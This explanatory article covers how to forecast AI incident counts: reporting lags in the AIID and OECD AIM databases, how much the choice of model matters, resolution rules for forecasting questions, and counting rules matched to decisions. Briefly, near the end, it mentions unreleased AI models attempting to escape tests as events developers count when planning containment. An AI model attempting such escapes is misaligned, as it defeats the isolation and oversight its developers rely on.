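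*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper about evaluating AI models, cites the totals of 149, 233 and 362 as evidence of accelerating harm. The yearly increase rose from 84 to 129, but the growth rate stayed almost the same. The paper also calls the figures severe underestimates, partly because of the high reporting thresholds in EU and Californian law. Much harm goes unreported, but AIID's incidents come mostly from the news, so those thresholds have little effect on its total.

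Late entries can also look like progress. Surfshark's copy of AIID showed 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth. The company suggested that AI developers were starting to prevent incidents, but editors had had little time to add incidents from the autumn. If all 26 incidents added later belonged to the second half of the year, its total would rise from 36 to 62, and the fall from the first half would be 29% instead of 59%. Late entries therefore can't explain the whole decline, but 2024 had far more incidents than 2023.

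An incomplete latest year also distorts a fitted trend. In an invented example, the true number of entries grows by 30% a year, and the early count for year 5 is too low by the same proportion as AIID's early count for 2023. A forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithms of the five yearly totals.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Forecast for year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
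| Complete totals | 100 | 130 | 169 | 220 | 286 | 1,060 |
| Year 5 counted early | 100 | 130 | 169 | 220 | 236 | 780 |

The fitted growth rate drops from 30% to 25%. A 17% error in one year's total makes the year 10 forecast 26% too low. Exponential smoothing can produce a larger error, because it gives the most weight to the newest counts, which are the least complete.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the latest year. A forecaster can also scale up that year's count by the percentage that earlier years' counts grew after they were first taken. Applying the 21% growth in the 2023 count to the early count for 2025 gives about 438, which is plausible because the 2025 total had already reached about 400. But one earlier year is weak evidence for a correction factor, and additions come in bursts. For example, one editor's research into Kosovo produced at least fifteen entries within three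 months.

### How much depends on the model

Even with complete data, forecasters have to decide how to extend a series, and that choice can affect the forecast more than the data does. Abraham and colleagues forecast deepfake incidents in AIID with three models, which predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month from the same data. The series had averaged 13.2 a month over its last eight months, so two models predicted a fall and one a rise.

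The AI Index's totals are just as ambiguous. If AIID's yearly total keeps rising by 129 incidents a year, it will reach about 1,000 in 2030. If it keeps rising by the same percentage as in 2025, it will reach about 3,300. Three yearly totals are too few to show which pattern will continue, and neither can continue forever.

Abraham and colleagues also propose forecasting the phase of a harm instead of the number of incidents. Their framework would produce a table of the chances that a harm moves from one phase to another. In their hypothetical illustration, a kind of harm in the "rare occurrence" phase has a 65% chance of staying there and a 30% chance of moving to "rapid expansion". A regulator may find this more useful than a count, because the framework suggests measures for each phase, such as early-warning monitoring or mandatory reporting. Incidents entered late would still affect the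 forecast, especially for harms with only a few incidents a year, because one more incident can change the phase.

### Questions that resolve on a count

Public forecasting sites need a rule for deciding which answer is correct. Good Judgment Open asked how many health care incidents and hazards the OECD's AIM would show for February to May 2026. Its organisers planned to read the monthly totals off AIM's chart "once chart data for May 2026 are available".

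Soon after the question opened, the crowd put a 72.5% chance on a total between 105 and 134, and only 2% on 165 or more. The sector's entries had grown by 75% a year earlier, and the same growth again would have brought the total to 180, so the crowd evidently expected a slowdown. There was good reason to distrust the 75% figure, because the OECD introduced new software between the 2024 and 2025 months being compared, and that change may have caused part of the growth.

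The question's rules do not mention revisions. The OECD says AIM's software processes events from one to four days earlier, so a chart read on 1 June would omit some events from the end of May. If the count rose from 133 that day to 136 a week later, the correct answer would move from one range to the next. The count could also change if the OECD relabelled entries from February or replaced a language model before the question closed. Someone who correctly guessed when the organisers would read the chart could therefore beat forecasters who knew a lot about AI in hospitals.

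The organisers could prevent this by stating in the rules that they will use the totals shown at noon UTC on 10 June, save a copy of the page, and ignore later changes. They could also say they will cancel the question if the OECD changes its method before that date.

Other questions don't depend on incident databases. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, on the prediction site Manifold, is about a single event, so ten separate accidents that cost $200 million each would not count. Ordinary software bugs and simple systems such as text recognition don't count either. Each death counts as $10 million, so an accident that killed 100 people would qualify without any other damage. Revisions to AIID or AIM can't change the answer, but someone still has to judge whether the disaster would have happened without the AI system.

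Another Manifold question, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, excludes accidents caused by an operator, pilot or driver. AIID could accept such an accident if an AI system had also contributed. A forecaster using AIID's past totals to bet on this question would need to remove those accidents first.

A clear rule can settle a close case even when people disagree about how important the case is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A count of all government restrictions on AI models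 would have included it.

### Which rule suits which decision

The right counting rule depends on what the forecaster's audience has to decide.

| What the record counts | What the forecast predicts | What would make it mislead | Denominator | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised harm only | Harms that reach the record | Changes in reporting; too few severe cases to show a trend | Use, such as miles driven or conversations | Setting insurance premiums and compensation funds |
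| Harm and near misses | Recorded dangerous situations, harmful or not | A scare that makes people report more; safeguards that turn harms into near misses | Use, with separate reporting rates for harms and near misses | Choosing which faults to fix first |
| Harm and hazards | Harms and warnings that reach the record | News interest; loose labels | AI-related news events, for a record drawn from the news | Staffing an office that reads the reports |
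| Harm and test failures | Harms, plus failures that developers find and disclose | More tests, harder tests or closer monitoring | Use for harms; runs of an unchanged test for failures | Planning test security and containment |
| Events involving undeployed systems | Events inside AI companies that become known | Voluntary disclosure by a few companies | Tasks or hours of internal use | Setting access and supervision for internal agents |

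**Realised harm.** An insurer that covers robotaxis needs to estimate how many people they will injure next year. Suppose claims rose from 10 to 20 while mileage rose from 20 million to 40 million. If the insurer assumes claims will double again, it forecasts 40. But if the operator plans to drive only 44 million miles, the steady rate of one claim per 2 million miles gives 22. Forecasting the claim rate and the mileage separately works better here because the operator knows how much it plans to drive.

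**Near misses.** Engineers deciding which fault to fix first can use a forecast of dangerous situations without converting it into a forecast of injuries. Anyone who wants to predict injuries needs to weight near misses by their chance of ending in harm, as nuclear regulators do with precursors. Adding near misses and injuries together counts them as equally important, which suits neither purpose.

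AIM's hazards include many events in which nothing went wrong. Of the 16 newest entries on its front page on 30 June 2026, eight were hazards, and three of those were about systems for preventing accidents or disasters. One was about a camera system that helps lifeguards at German swimming pools spot people in danger. The software's explanation for labelling it a hazard was partly that the system "could plausibly lead to preventing harm". Another was about an app that Mexican students had built to predict forest fires.

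A forecast that includes such entries partly predicts how often the press will write about new AI projects. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) divides the counts by the volume of AI news, which corrects for growth in coverage but not for loose labels. OECD has also sorted AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while its number of harmful events rises, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean a falling risk.

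These entries still take time for an office that has to read everything, so Cebrian and colleagues' forecast makes sense for deciding how many officials it needs. If each entry takes two hours and an official has 150 working hours a month, the recent rate of about 670 entries a month would require nine officials. The forecast's middle scenario would require 13, and its highest more than 33. An office that handled only incidents would need about six at the January 2026 rate.

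A developer deciding how securely to isolate its tests needs to predict the number of escape attempts. If the tests and monitoring stay the same, it can multiply the past rate of escape attempts per run by the number of runs it has planned.

Developers can compare the number of internal incidents involving undeployed systems with the number of tasks their own agents carry out. Outsiders usually can't, so they mainly forecast what companies will disclose or investigators will uncover. These incidents also overlap with test failures, since many tests involve unreleased models. A forecaster who predicts the two categories separately and adds the results would double-count an unreleased model's escape from a test.

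### The minimum a forecaster should state

Checking a forecast later requires at least five pieces of information. This invented example is for a forecast of AIID's total for 2027.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Harm and near harm, without issues |
| Version | AIID editors' guide, version 2, dated 1 October 2026 |
| Snapshot date | Historical data from an export on 5 January 2027; result from an export on 5 January 2029 |
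| Unit | One per incident entry dated 2027, however many people the incident harmed |
| Exposure | Unknown, so the forecast is for entries and not for harm per use |

Readers can see from the counting rule which classes of event the total includes. If Cebrian and colleagues had left the rule out of their forecast, comparing their 844 with the later 435 would have looked valid.

The version should include the software as well as the written definition, because the OECD could replace a language model without changing its written rules. Forecasts by category also need the version of the classification scheme. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the scheme would solve that but make old and new categories hard to compare.

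The snapshot date helps readers judge how complete the data were. Surfshark dated its copy, so readers can see that editors had only 16 days after the end of 2023 to add that year's last incidents. Our World in Data states that its series came from the 2025 AI Index and was retrieved on 8 April 2025. A forecast also needs a date for the data used to score it, and those data should be about as complete as the data behind the forecast. In the example, the forecaster would use only years up to 2025, for which editors had at least a year to add late entries, and would wait until January 2029 to score the total for 2027.

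The unit of counting matters most when one event can produce several entries or one entry can cover thousands of people. A forecaster who predicts "incidents" in AIM is predicting entries, some of which will be duplicates. Forecasting the number of victims requires a different source.

Exposure is the hardest item to fill in. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. A forecaster in that position can still predict the number of entries and write "unknown" next to exposure, so that readers don't interpret a rise in entries as a rise in danger per use.
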